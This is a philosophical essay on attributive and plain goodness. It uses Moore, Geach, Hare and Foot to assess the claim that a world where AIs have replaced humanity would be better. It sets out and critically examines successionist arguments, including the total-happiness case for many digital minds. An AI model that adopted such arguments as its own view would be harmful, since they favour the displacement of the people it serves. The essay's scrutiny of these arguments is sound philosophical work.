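# Attributive goodness and whether one world can be better than another

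## The claim that a world of AIs would be better

In moral philosophy, attributive goodness is the goodness that a thing has as a member of some kind. A good knife is good as a knife, and a good thief is good as a thief. Many philosophers also believe in plain goodness, or goodness *simpliciter*, which is not goodness as a kind of thing, for a purpose or for someone. In 1956 Peter Geach denied that plain goodness exists, arguing that "good" always needs a noun to complete it, and philosophers have disagreed about it ever since. The dispute matters to ethics because theorists who rank whole outcomes have usually had plain goodness in mind when they say, for instance, that it would be better for a war to end this year than next.

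It also bears on a claim about the future of humanity. Take two worlds. In World H humanity continues. In World A humanity has gone and only AIs remain. The claim is this:

> World A would be a better world than World H.

Each of these is what philosophers call a possible world, a complete way everything could be. A state of affairs is any way things are or could be, such as there being no humans or there being a cup on the table, and a possible world is the largest sort of state of affairs. Shiller makes a very similar claim in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that providing a significantly better world may involve replacing our species with artificial creatures who have better lives. This is a form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or desirable for AI to replace humanity.

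The test sentence ranks two outcomes, regardless of how either comes about. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) divides ethics into a theory of the right, which specifies which actions are right and wrong, and a theory of value, which specifies which states of affairs are good and evil. The test sentence belongs to the theory of value. Someone could therefore accept it and still think it monstrous to kill a single person to bring about World A, or reject it and still think that humans may choose to have no more children. Moving from the ranking to a conclusion about what anyone should do requires a principle that connects the two theories. The best-known such principle comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore.

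### Moore's picture of goodness

In the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore held that "good" stands for a simple property that no one can define, and he compared it with yellow. One can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but yellow has no parts. A physicist can name the light-vibrations that go with the colour, but those vibrations are not what we see when we see yellow. Similarly, if everything good turned out to be pleasant, this would be a finding about which things are good, not a definition of goodness. Moore's main evidence was that someone who calls pleasure good means more than that pleasure is pleasure. Whatever definition a philosopher proposes, one can still sensibly ask whether what fits it is good.

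"Simple" does not mean all-or-nothing. On Moore's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, basic moral judgements ascribe goodness or badness to states of affairs, and some states have more goodness than others. Height is a helpful comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) uses: one person is taller than another if her height is greater, and one state of affairs is better than another if its value is greater. Write V(w) for the amount of goodness in a world w. The test sentence then comes to

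V(A) > V(H).

Moore tied duty to the same quantity, arguing by elimination in a later chapter, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*. He thought that to call an action our absolute duty is to call it unique in value. This cannot mean that the action is the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because the same would then be true of every dutiful action. So it must mean that the whole world will be better if the agent performs this action than if the agent takes any alternative. In symbols, an action is a duty if V of the resulting world is greater than V of the world that any alternative would produce, and permissible if V is at least as great. Moore allowed no exceptions. Even the rule against murder amounts, on his account, to the claim that murder never causes as much good as refraining from it.

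The elimination works only for someone who accepts its premise that duty is a matter of being unique in value. A person who thinks a promise binds simply because she made it has no reason to accept this. Moore soon gave up part of the position. Bertrand Russell pointed out that if "ought" means "will produce the most good", then "one ought to do what will produce the most good" is an empty repetition, the same fault Moore had found in others' definitions of "good". Moore agreed, and from then on treated the principle as a substantive truth about what we ought to do. This is a version of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

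For a consequentialist, the test sentence bears on what people ought to do. If V(A) is greater than V(H), and no other achievable world has a greater V than A, they have a duty to bring World A about. This doesn't settle which of the two worlds has the greater V. Moore thought the chief goods were personal love and the appreciation of beauty, and he found it absurd to prefer a world with only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. By his list, World A would be better only if AIs could love and appreciate beauty, and did enough of both.

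The closest precursor to the test sentence is in *Hedonism*, another chapter of the same book. Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the previous generation, had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. Moore replied by imagining two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in the most exquisite proportions, and the other is a single heap of filth. He asked whether it is irrational to hold that it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and he could not help thinking that it is better. He conceded that the case was extreme, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it.

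Nobody lives in either of Moore's worlds, so the beautiful one cannot be better *for* anybody. If the comparison makes sense at all, it must be a comparison of plain goodness. World A is a less extreme case because it has inhabitants, and if they are conscious, things can go well or badly for them. But the usual argument for preferring World A also relies on plain goodness. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics of human-AI society, describes this argument in order to resist it. According to the argument, a human life is fragile, prone to suffering and takes a lot of resources to sustain, and the same resources could support many more digital minds. A hundred trillion of them in datacentres, each barely happy, would have more happiness in total than we do.

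Suppose ten billion humans each have a happiness of 100, and each of the hundred trillion AIs has a happiness of 0.1. The humans' happiness adds up to one trillion and the AIs' to ten trillion, but no AI experiences that larger total, and each is a thousand times less happy than a human. Anyone who thinks the larger total makes World A better must therefore think that such a sum matters from no one's point of view in particular. *Eigenism* avoids this conclusion by refusing to evaluate populations from an impartial "view from nowhere".

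### Four readings of "better"

"Better" in the test sentence may mean something other than "plainly better". *In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland 2015) contrasts being good full stop with being good as a particular kind of thing, good for a particular purpose, and good for some thing or being. "Better" has the same four readings, and people use all four in ordinary talk.

Many people think it is better that the United Kingdom pardoned Alan Turing than if it had let his conviction stand. Turing had been dead for decades, so it is hard to see how the pardon could have done him any good, and most people who are glad of it don't seem to be judging it by a standard for pardons. On the face of it, they mean that it was simply better. By contrast, a new can opener is better than the old one as a can opener, lettuce is better for you than biscuits, and one textbook may be better than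 another for teaching introductory logic, even if the other is the deeper book.

Something can be better on one of these readings without being better on another. If Mack is a better thief than Jack, he is better as a thief, but it doesn't follow that it is better if Mack is at large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of John, a villain in excellent health. One can grant that John's health is good for him and still deny that it is good in itself that he is healthy, or even insist that it is bad.

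The test sentence means something different on each reading. Its grammar suggests comparison within a kind, since "a better world" has the same form as "a better can opener". Knowing what a can opener is gives someone a fair idea of what makes one better than another, but it is much less obvious that knowing what a world is does the same for worlds. If "better" means better for someone, the sentence is incomplete until the speaker says for whom. World A might be better for AIs and World H better for humans, and those claims do not conflict. On the purpose reading, the sentence could be straightforwardly true, because a world of AIs might well be better for factoring large numbers or settling distant galaxies. A listener who does not share the purpose can accept this without caring about it.

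So a speaker who wants the sentence to count against the humans who would lose by World A, whatever those humans want, seems to have only the plain reading left, though some philosophers try to build plain goodness out of the other kinds. One proposal is that what is plainly good is good from the point of view of the universe, as what is good for Jack is good from Jack's point of view, but this requires explaining how the universe could have a point of view. Another, which John Rawls attributed to the utilitarians, is that plain goodness is the sum of what is good for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a day in the sun in the wrong outfit is bad for your tan line, yet nobody would include tan lines in the sum. Anyone who defends this proposal therefore has to explain which things count. The question arises immediately for World A because its only inhabitants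 are AIs, and many people would dispute whether an AI's good belongs in the sum with a person's or should be left out like a tan line's.

### Three charges against the plain reading

Some critics of plain goodness hold that talk of it is meaningless. Imagine someone who says that Lyon is nearer than Marseille and, when asked "nearer to what?", answers "just nearer". The speaker has left out the reference point, so there is no claim to assess as true or false. Cosker-Rowland attributes to Geach, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Paul Ziff the view that calling something "just good" is either a shortened way of ascribing some other kind of goodness to it or meaningless. If they are right, neither the successionist who calls World A plainly better nor the defender of humanity who replies that World H is plainly better has made a claim.

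Another objection is that the words make sense but the property they describe does not exist. In the same way, people at witch trials understood the accusations, but every accusation was false because there were no witches. Cosker-Rowland attributes this view to Richard Kraut. On this view, it is false that World A is plainly better and also false that World H is.

A long-running argument about punishment shows why it matters whether claims about plain goodness are meaningless or false. Retributivists hold, and their opponents deny, that it would be good to punish a terrible wrongdoer even if the punishment deterred, reformed and benefited no one. If the notion of plain goodness is meaningless, then, as Cosker-Rowland observes, this is a pseudo-debate. If the notion is meaningful but the property does not exist, the debate is real and the retributivists are wrong. The same applies to an argument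 over whether World A would be plainly better.

The remaining objection is that even if talk of plain goodness has a meaning and the property exists, neither gives anyone a reason to do anything. World A might contain more iron than World H, but that would give no one a reason to bring World A about. Perhaps plain goodness is like that. Piller (2014) asks, once we have attended to what is good for people, "what room is left for goodness?" A follower of Moore will answer that goodness by its very nature explains why we ought to respond to it. Cosker-Rowland similarly suggests that "X is good *simpliciter*" means the same as "X is desirable for its own sake". If that is right, a property that gave no one a reason to desire anything would not be plain goodness, and the critic would have to claim instead that no such property exists.

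An argument for one of these charges does not establish another. Stated in full, the charges exclude one another, because a notion cannot be both meaningless and meaningful, and a property must exist before it can fail to give reasons. Cosker-Rowland notes that if there is no concept of plain goodness, there is no property answering to it either, but that the lack of a property does not show that the concept is confused. Even proving that plain goodness is meaningless would not prove that the test sentence is false. An argument about how the word "good" works concerns meaning, and if it fails, someone may still doubt that anything has the property. Anyone who argues that nobody need care about plain goodness assumes that we understand what it would be. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, finds that much of the debate so far has consisted of arguments about the concepts, which are illuminating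 but not yet decisive, and that progress may come instead from asking which properties we need to account for our considered judgements about what has value.

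## Geach's argument that "good" needs a noun

The best-known argument that talk of plain goodness is meaningless comes from Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956). Geach borrowed two terms from grammar, where an adjective is attributive when it stands before its noun, as in "a red book", and predicative when it follows a verb, as in "this book is red". He gave both terms a logical meaning. Pigden notes in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990) that the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross had already used them in ethics in 1930. Ross had granted that "good" has an attributive use, but Geach claimed that it has no other use.

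### The splitting test

Take a phrase of the form "an A B", where A is an adjective and B is a noun. In Geach's sense, A is predicative if "x is an A B" splits up logically into "x is a B" and "x is A", and attributive if it does not. "Red" is predicative, because to be a red book is to be a book and to be red. "Big" is attributive. To see why, suppose that "big" did split, and take some big flea:

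1. It is a flea, and it is big.
2. Every flea is an animal, so it is an animal, and it is big.
3. So it is a big animal.

If "x is a big flea" could be split into "x is a flea" and "x is big," then, because fleas are animals, a big flea would be a big animal. No flea is a big animal, and the split is the only doubtful step in the argument. The same steps would prove that a small elephant is a small animal.

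Some adjectives fail the test more obviously. A forged banknote is not a banknote, and someone's putative father may not be their father. Medieval logicians called such an adjective *alienans*, because it alienates the noun from what it normally applies to. Geach thought that "bad" was "something like" this. Bad food is still food, but we can't assume that whatever is true of food is true of bad food. Food supports life, for example, but bad food may not. "Good" doesn't resemble "forged" even in this way, because whatever is true of food as such is true of good food, so Geach needed a separate argument for "good".

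Geach imagines two people looking at a distant object. One can see that it is red but cannot make out what it is. The other has sharper eyes but is colour-blind, and can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. Geach thought it plainly impossible to learn that something is a good car in the same way, by combining one person's report that it is good with another's that it is a car. He concluded that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad", only being a good or bad so-and-so. In his view, anyone who calls something "a good thing" is either using "thing" in place of a more informative noun or trying to say something that cannot be said.

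### What "attributive" means

Geach never explained what it means for a phrase to "split up logically". Rind and Tillinghast, in *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* (2008), find two different ideas in his examples. On the first, an adjective is attributive if "x is an A B" does not work in arguments the way "x is a B and x is A" does. The flea example fits this idea well. On the second, an adjective is attributive if nobody can use it to say anything true or false without a noun for it to modify.

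Rind and Tillinghast argue that if attributiveness is a matter of inference, Geach fails to show that either "bad" or "good" is attributive. He would need an argument that fails with "good" or "bad" but would succeed with an ordinary predicative adjective such as "red". One candidate is "That is good; that is a car; so that is a good car". If both premises make sense, the conclusion can fail to follow only because "good" has changed its meaning, and a change of meaning would also invalidate the same argument about a red car. The inference from "food supports life" to "bad food supports life" doesn't set "bad" apart from "red" either. If the premise means that all food supports life, the conclusion follows, but the premise is false. If it means that most food does, nothing follows about bad food or red food.

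If an attributive adjective is incomplete without a noun, then in the car example a person who says "that thing in the distance, whatever it is, is good" has not yet said anything, so the friend has nothing to combine with the news that it is a car. Rind and Tillinghast therefore define an attributive adjective as one that forms a usable predicate only in combination with a noun, and they treat the failed inferences as a symptom of this dependence on a noun. Knowles (2022), in *Geach's "Good" and "Bad", Attributive After All*, defends Geach against them by arguing that Geach's distinction depends on what an adjective modifies. If John is an American athlete, he is American and he is an athlete. If he is a good athlete, he need not be a good person, because "good" modifies "athlete" and not John. But Knowles agrees with Rind and Tillinghast that the failed inferences are a symptom.

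After this repair, the car example will persuade people who already hear "it's good, whatever it is" as unfinished, but it no longer proves much to anyone who doubts the conclusion. Moore would have said that "it is good" is a complete statement. He could explain the example by saying that things are good because of their other features, so we usually have to find out what something is like before we can tell whether it is good. Pigden makes this point, which is compatible with there being such a thing as plain goodness. Rind and Tillinghast themselves claim only that Geach's arguments are not the non-starters that critics took them for.

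### Names

People do say "A is good", with no noun after "good", when A is the name of an individual. Geach replied that the name implies a noun, because to keep using a name is to keep referring to the same *something*, such as the same man for "Peter Geach" or the same river for "the Thames". Someone who overheard a conversation about Seggie in a country house, without knowing whether Seggie was a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog, would not be able to follow it. If Seggie is a man, "Seggie is good" means that Seggie is a good man, unless the context suggests something else, such as a good deer-stalker.

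Pigden doubts that names supply nouns so reliably. People named Venus long before they knew that planets are the same sort of thing as the earth. When astronomers found this out, nobody concluded that Venus had never existed. And someone who says today that John Locke is good probably means that he is a good philosopher, but we don't get "philosopher" from his name. The second point does Geach little harm, since he allowed context to override the name and needs only that some noun is always available.

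The test sentence already supplies a noun, because "World A" names a world. On Geach's account, "World A is good" therefore means "World A is a good world". Much then depends on whether "world" can give "good" a definite meaning, as "man" and "river" do.

### One meaning without one shared feature

Geach argued against two groups, whom he called the Objectivists and the Oxford Moralists. Nieswandt (2018), in *Grammar and Function*, identifies his main targets as Moore among the Objectivists and R. M. Hare among the Oxford Moralists. Geach himself also names Ross as an Objectivist.

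The Objectivists would accept everything Geach said about good cars. But they held that "good" has a different, predicative sense in sentences such as "pleasure is good", and that this sense is the one that matters to philosophy. Moore's comparison of good with yellow fits this view, since "x is a yellow car" splits into "x is a car" and "x is yellow". Geach objected that the everyday uses of "good" are not as ambiguous as the Objectivists claimed. Aristotle's Greek word *agathos* has much the same range of uses, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the English word just had several unrelated meanings. It is more likely that both words express a single concept.

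He also complained that nobody had explained what a "non-natural" attribute is. The logician Gottlob Frege had argued that the number 7 is not a figure, the mark we write on paper. Geach compared the Objectivists to someone who answers Frege by saying that 7 *is* a figure, only a non-natural one. He added that they could not explain their special sense of "good" by pointing to remarks like "pleasure is good", because whether such remarks mean anything was in dispute. The complaint about "non-natural" gives Moore something to explain but doesn't show that he can't explain it. Pigden, who doesn't believe that non-natural properties exist, finds the concept perfectly intelligible.

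The Oxford Moralists drew a different lesson from the variety of good things. A good knife has one set of features, which Geach labels UVW, and a good stomach has another, XYZ. If "good" described things, they reasoned, it would have to mean UVW for knives and XYZ for stomachs, which would make it hopelessly ambiguous. The speaker is commending something in both cases, so they concluded that commending must be the word's main function. Ring, in *Meaning and Deeds*, gives the general pattern of the argument as an inference that because "good" does not name a property, we are commending something when we call it good, not describing it.

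Geach answered with an analogy from arithmetic. The square of 2 is double 2, and the square of 3 is treble 3, but "square of" has the same meaning in both cases. No single multiplier turns every number into its square, yet each number has a definite square. Geach thought "good" works the same way. The features that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, and no single feature belongs to all good things. The word is still not ambiguous, and the features it requires for a given noun do not depend on anybody's tastes.

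He used the same analogy to answer an objection about hygrometers, which measure humidity. The objection is that someone can understand "good hygrometer" without knowing what hygrometers are for, so the phrase must commend without describing. Geach replied that they understand it only in the way that someone who doesn't know how many people live on the island of Sark understands "the square of the number of people in Sark". In both cases, they know how they could find out what the phrase stands for.

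The analogy shows that a word can have one meaning without picking out one shared feature. But Pigden points out that Geach never gave the rule for "good". It is as if someone wrote an essay on squares, reporting that 2² = 4, that 5² = 25 and that every whole number has a square, without saying that you square a number by multiplying it by itself. Every number has a square, but Geach did not think that "good" applies to every noun, so without the rule we cannot work out which nouns it applies to.

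Geach also gave an account of how "good" affects choice. Calling a man a good burglar is usually no recommendation, though it might be to a commando leader who needs burglars for a special job. In general, calling something a good A can be expected to influence only someone who happens to want an A. Geach made an exception for human acts because nobody can avoid choosing how to act, whereas people can do without knives and burglars. Whether something is a good or bad human act therefore bears on everyone's choices, whatever else they want. He added that a good chess move, though it is a human act, need not be a good human act.

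### Good and bad events

Late in the paper Geach moved from things to happenings. We can talk sensibly about a good or bad human act, he argued, but not about a good or bad event, or a good or bad thing to happen. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Good" needs a noun, and the noun must bring with it a standard for being a good one.
2. "Event", like "thing", brings no such standard.
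3. So "good event" has no sense, unless the context tells us what sort of event is meant.

For the second step, Geach compared goodness with sameness. If someone asks whether this is the same river as yesterday, we know how to go about answering, but if they ask whether it is the same *thing*, we don't until they say what sort of thing they mean. It is equally useless to ask whether "the same event" is still going on, because "event" is, he says, "too empty a word" to settle what counts as the same event or as a good one.

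Geach's example is the murder of Julius Caesar. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism. But Caesar wanted people to worship him as a god, and for such a man it was a good fate. As something the murderers did, it was a good or bad act. These judgments are compatible, and Geach held that it would be senseless to ask further whether the event itself was good or bad.

The replacement of humanity by AIs is an event, so we can treat it in the same way. It would be a bad thing to happen to a species of animal. It might be a good fate for people who had always wanted AI successors, and it might be a good or bad act by whoever carried it out. If Geach is right, someone who then asks whether it would be a good thing to happen, full stop, is not asking a meaningful question. Opponents of replacement can still call it a bad human act, a description that Geach thought should matter to anybody,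 but only if somebody acts. Suppose that humans have fewer and fewer children, each couple for decent reasons of its own, until only AIs are left. Perhaps nobody has acted badly. Many people would still want to say that it was a terrible thing to happen, but on Geach's view they would have to say what it was terrible for.

Geach's argument against good events needs more than the thesis that "good" is attributive. "Event" is a noun, so "good event" meets any requirement that "good" have a noun. Peters (2026) argues in *Geach Is Right, but God Is Good* that the thesis requires only a noun. On his reading, when Geach wrote that there is only being a good or bad "so-and-so", he meant that we must understand some noun, and he did not say that it must stand for a kind of thing. Peters wants to keep "God is good" meaningful for believers who hold that God belongs to no kind. His reading seems fair,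 but it means that Geach could not have ruled out good events by the thesis alone. Geach also needed the premise that the noun must supply a standard of goodness, an idea that Thomson later developed with her notion of goodness-fixing kinds.

The comparison with sameness gives that premise little support. We can usually tell whether this is the same pebble as yesterday, yet "pebble" gives us little idea of what a good one would be like. Some words for events do come with standards; farmers, for example, know what a good harvest is. We therefore have to check noun by noun whether a word is empty of such standards. In any case, the test sentence is not about an event, since the replacement of humanity is only one event in the history of World A.

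### "A good world"

Geach's only remark about worlds is in a footnote on the last page. He had been criticising philosophers who think that, besides doing good and avoiding evil, there is *the* right act for each occasion. He notes that some people have applied this idea to God and concluded that God would have to create the best of all possible worlds, so that either our world is the best possible or there is no good God. Geach declines to go into the matter, and says only that we should expect of a good Creator "a good world, not the right world".

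On Geach's own principles, "a good world" makes sense only if the word "world" or the context supplies a standard. The context may supply one, since he is talking about a Creator, and a world that somebody has made could be good by its maker's standards, as a piece of work is. That would match the exception he allowed for "event". But it would be little use to a successionist because, as with the purpose reading of "better", people who did not share the builders' aims could agree that the world was good in this sense without caring.

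The alternative is that "world" has its own standard of goodness, as "knife" does. Geach would concede a lot by accepting this, because "World A would be a better world than World H" would then be as meaningful as "this is a better knife than that one", even if "good" means nothing without a noun. He could still deny that the sentence guides anyone's actions. On his account of choice, calling something a better thing of its kind influences people who are choosing a thing of that kind. A Creator chooses between worlds, but the rest of us choose between actions, so Geach would want to know whether bringing about World A was a good or bad human act.

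It would be unfair to build a theory of worlds on one line in a footnote mainly about the word "right". Still, Geach wrote the line a page after dismissing good and bad events, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two. "World", at least in the philosophers' sense, also does better than "event" on his test of sameness. Possible worlds are complete, so any difference, even in the position of one cup, makes a different world. We therefore know exactly when we have the same world again, but we can't infer from this what a good world is like.

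### Hare's reply

Hare replied in the same journal four months later. Knowles reports that Hare began by saying he would not attack the thesis that "good" is attributive, because he agreed with it. He disagreed with Geach about where the standards come from. According to *R. M. Hare*, Burgess-Jackson's annotated bibliography of Hare's work, Hare thought Geach was right about functional words, such as "hygrometer", and wrong about non-functional ones, such as "sunset". To know what a hygrometer is, you have to know what it is for, and this tells you what a good one does. A sunset isn't for anything, so knowing what the word "sunset" means doesn't tell you what people mean when they call one good.

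Hare added that a functional word after "good" is normally a sign that the speaker is *not* making a moral judgement. He criticised Geach for treating "man" as though it were functional too. Burgess-Jackson suggests that Geach would have thought this criticism begged the question, since he believed, like Aristotle, that there is a specific good for human beings. But Geach had not argued for that in the paper. He admitted that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife", and said only that he thought the difficulty could be overcome.

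Knowles answers on Geach's behalf that Geach needed to show only that "good" describes things, and that how we arrive at the standard is a separate matter. This gives up too much, because Geach had said that once we know what "A" means, what "a good A" means does not depend on people's tastes. If the meaning of "sunset" contains no standard, that claim is false of sunsets, and taste is an obvious candidate to supply the standard.

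Hare also complained that Geach's "Oxford Moralists" were a composite, and that Geach should have named people. He said Geach had confused guiding someone's choice with influencing it. If I tell you which route is best, I guide you whether or not I influence you. Hare thought Geach had conceded the main point anyway by agreeing that a person choosing between knives will normally choose one he thinks good. So "good" guides action, Hare argued, and a word can do that only if it is to some degree prescriptive, meaning that it is used to tell people what to choose and not merely to describe. Pigden calls this a fair retort, since Geach never explained how a purely descriptive word could guide choice so reliably, but he thinks an explanation is possible. If a good fly-spray is one that does what people require of fly-sprays, then calling it good describes it, and anyone who shares those requirements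 has a reason to choose it.

"World" looks much more like "sunset" than like "hygrometer". If so, Hare's view lets successionists say meaningfully that World A would be better, but only as a way of commending World A, by standards that the word "world" doesn't supply. Someone who says the same of World H is commending World H. Neither has discovered which world has more of some property, as Moore would have them do and as many successionists want. Geach raised a further difficulty for this sort of view in the 1960s. A person who says "*if* World A would be better, we should build it" is not commending World A. Yet "better" must mean the same there as it does in "World A would be better", or we could not infer from the two sentences that we should build it. Ring replies that the speaker imagines the commendation without making it, just as someone who says "if he promises" imagines a promise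 without making one. Philosophers still dispute that reply.

These arguments are not enough to defeat the test sentence. Geach made a good case that "good" often takes its standard from a noun, and his analogy with squares shows how it can do so without being ambiguous. Ross and Hare accepted that much. But he did not show that "good" can never work in any other way, since his example of the distant car persuades only people who already think so. He also did not argue that "world" is as empty as "event", and the footnote suggests that he did not believe it. A successionist who speaks of "a better world" has already supplied a noun. Geach's remaining challenge is to say what makes a world good *as a world*, and someone who thinks that World H is the better world has to answer it too.

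## Foot's argument against better and worse states of affairs

Philippa Foot (1920–2010) distrusted talk of goodness in the abstract as much as Geach did. Hursthouse (2012), in *Philippa Ruth Foot*, describes a 1961 paper in which Foot argued that the standards for a good knife, a good farmer or a good father come from the meanings of the words. If a tribe used "a good F" of men who offered their children for sacrifice, we would not translate "F" as "father", though we might try "priest". "State of affairs" carries no such standard, and Foot could have dismissed "good state of affairs" on that ground, as Geach dismissed "good event". Her main argument instead accepts that the phrase makes sense in some situations and asks which ones.

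Foot made this argument in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues", her presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. She published it in 1983, then published an expanded and partly reworded version in 1985. Samuel Scheffler replied to both versions later that year in "Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues".

### Why consequentialism is hard to shake off

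Foot began by observing that utilitarianism can "haunt" even people who reject it. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by how much well-being they contain. Boyer (2020), in *Philippa Foot, l'utilitarisme et la promesse*, notes that Foot objected to its consequentialism, not its view of well-being. Her argument therefore also applies to Moore, although he did not rank outcomes by pleasure alone.

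She traced the haunting to what she called a "rather simple thought", which is the first premise in this piece of reasoning:

1. Preferring a worse state of affairs to a better one is never right.
2. Sometimes an act that justice forbids would lead to a better state of affairs than any alternative would.
3. So in those cases it cannot be right to refrain from the act.

Most opponents of consequentialism accept the second premise and attack the first. They then have to explain why morality would ever require us to make things worse. Foot thought they had already gone wrong by agreeing to answer that question, and Boyer reports that she had Thomas Nagel in mind. Foot herself rejected the second premise because she doubted that any outcome is better than another "in the sense that consequentialism requires".

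The first premise is also more contentious than it looks. It resembles the truism that people should act as well as they can, but a person can accept that truism without believing that acting well consists in producing good outcomes.

### Good for whom, and according to whom

On Foot's account, as Boyer presents it, people who say it is a good thing that something happened usually have in mind those who benefit. Suppose a goalkeeper slips and the visiting team scores. A visiting supporter says it's a good thing he slipped, and a home supporter says it's a bad thing. They agree about what happened, and they do not contradict each other, because each is speaking for one side. Boyer's own example is the speed of leopards, which is good for leopards and presumably bad for gazelles. It is hard to know what it would mean to ask whether leopards' speed is good *in itself*.

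Consequentialists cannot use "better" in this relative way, since a ranking that varied with the speaker's side could not tell everyone which act is right. They might specify that they mean better "from a moral point of view". Foot thought this only hid the difficulty. Consequentialists and their opponents disagree about what morality requires, so neither can assume that both know what the moral point of view is. In the 1985 version she wrote that "good state of affairs from a moral point of view" "may mean nothing". She added that even if a consequentialist theory gives the phrase a meaning, it may still refer to nothing, just as chemists once gave "phlogiston" a clear meaning although there was no phlogiston.

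People sometimes call an event good without seeming to take anyone's side. After a narrow escape from disaster, for example, they say it's a good thing so many lives were saved. Foot accepted this without asking "good for whom?" and explained it by the virtue of benevolence. The "proper end of benevolence is the good of others", so a benevolent person is glad when others fare well, whoever they are. If a rescue party can save either a small group or a large one, a benevolent person would favour saving the larger group, and it makes sense to call that the better outcome.

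But justice is a virtue too, and for Foot it includes rules about fair distribution, telling the truth and respecting rights. We may pursue the ends of benevolence only within those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes two cases from another of her papers that illustrate this limit. In Rescue I, you are driving a jeep along a shore to save someone from the incoming tide when you notice five other people whom you could save instead. In Rescue II, you can reach the five only by running over and killing someone else. Foot thought you may save the five in Rescue I but not in Rescue II.

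Applied to these cases, Foot's address implies that you can sensibly compare the two outcomes in Rescue I, and that it is better if five people live than if one does. In Rescue II, justice has already ruled out driving on, so the driver who stops never compares the outcomes and does not judge that five deaths are better than one. Foot denied that such a driver is less benevolent than one who drives on.

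Foot also explained the pull of consequentialism this way. We look at Rescue II, as we looked at Rescue I, from the viewpoint of someone whose only virtue is benevolence. We then treat "the best state of affairs" as a standard outside morality by which to test all of it. She thought the phrase belongs within morality, where it describes what benevolence aims at. In a later note that Boyer quotes, Foot said that she did not want to get rid of the expression, only to put it in its proper place. She compared this to an architect's need to know whether a pillar supports the whole building or just an interior arch.

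A consequentialist will object that anyone can compare outcomes without mentioning a virtue. Boyer stresses that Foot defined benevolence in terms of well-being, not the other way round, so we can work out which outcome contains more well-being in Rescue II as easily as in Rescue I. Foot can agree. But if "worse" just means "containing less well-being", the first premise becomes the claim that it can never be right to prefer an outcome with less well-being, which utilitarians believe and their opponents are free to deny. This reply is the most persuasive part of Foot's case, and it does not require any phrase to be meaningless.

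### The sentence Foot removed

In 1983 she went further, writing that the expression "good state of affairs" belongs in cases where benevolence is free to act. It "has no meaning" when we apply it to something it would be illicit to do, allow or wish for, together with its results. Scheffler points out that the rest of her argument could support either of two conclusions. One is that nobody can meaningfully compare outcomes when one of them would result from an unjust act. The other is that people can compare them, but should not do so when deciding what to do, since they must not perform the act anyway. The words "has no meaning" favour the first conclusion.

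Foot cut those words from the 1985 version. She kept the lines that followed, about what a benevolent person wishes for. In the abstract, such a person wishes for as little loss and harm as possible. But he does not wish anyone, himself included, to kill in order to minimise killings. So he need not regard such a killing and its results, taken together, as the better state of affairs.

These lines show what a good person wants, but they don't rule out applying "better" to the outcome. Someone benevolent who had no sense of justice might well wish for the one killing, since it would leave more people alive. If a good person does not wish for it, this is probably because he is also just.

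Scheffler thinks the cut left Foot's position largely unchanged, because she still held that the comparison lacks any clear sense in ordinary moral thought. Boyer finds her final view unclear, and notes that she also believed in genuine moral dilemmas, which seem to involve comparing such outcomes. The cut does matter for the test sentence. In the 1983 version, Foot claims that one class of comparisons is meaningless, which she would have to prove. The 1985 version puts the burden on the consequentialist instead. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's obituary of Foot describes the paper as a challenge to say what it means for a state of affairs to be "good, period". A follower of Moore could try to meet that challenge, and would defeat the argument if they succeeded.

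### Scheffler's replies

Scheffler gives three reasons for thinking that Foot has not broken the spell. The first concerns the claim about meaning. When someone asks whether telling a lie or infringing a right might produce a better state of affairs, he says, we still understand the words. Non-consequentialists often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would have better results on the whole. This would be nonsense if the benefits and harms of different people could not be added up, but Foot did not think such addition was impossible. She wrote of the important place that "maximum welfare" has in morality.

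An example from Bernard Williams, which Boyer discusses, supports Scheffler. Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. The man Jim would shoot dies either way, so the shooting would be better for nineteen captives and worse for none. Someone who believes that justice forbids Jim to shoot can still understand this, without adding one person's benefits to another's. Foot might reply that the example shows only what is better *for* the captives. But the rescue of the larger group was also better for the people rescued, and in that case she was willing to speak of a better state of affairs.

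It would also be strange if the meaning of a remark depended on facts the speaker had yet to discover. Suppose a landslide kills one villager and blocks a flood that would have drowned five. A neighbour says that this is better than if the five had drowned. A week later the police find that someone set off the landslide to stop the flood, knowing it would kill the villager. The neighbour may want to take the remark back, but it was not meaningless all along. Scheffler is right about the 1983 claim, and Foot did well to drop it. His objection does less damage to the 1985 version, because a consequentialist needs the comparison to have a meaning that also makes the first premise compelling.

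Scheffler's next objection is that the puzzle survives even if we stop talking about states of affairs. The puzzle concerns what he calls agent-centred restrictions, which forbid an act even when a single violation would reduce the total number of violations and have no other morally relevant effects. An example is a ban on killing one innocent person even to prevent five such killings. Scheffler asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" To feel the force of this question, we only need to count the violations and agree that having none is morally preferable to having any.

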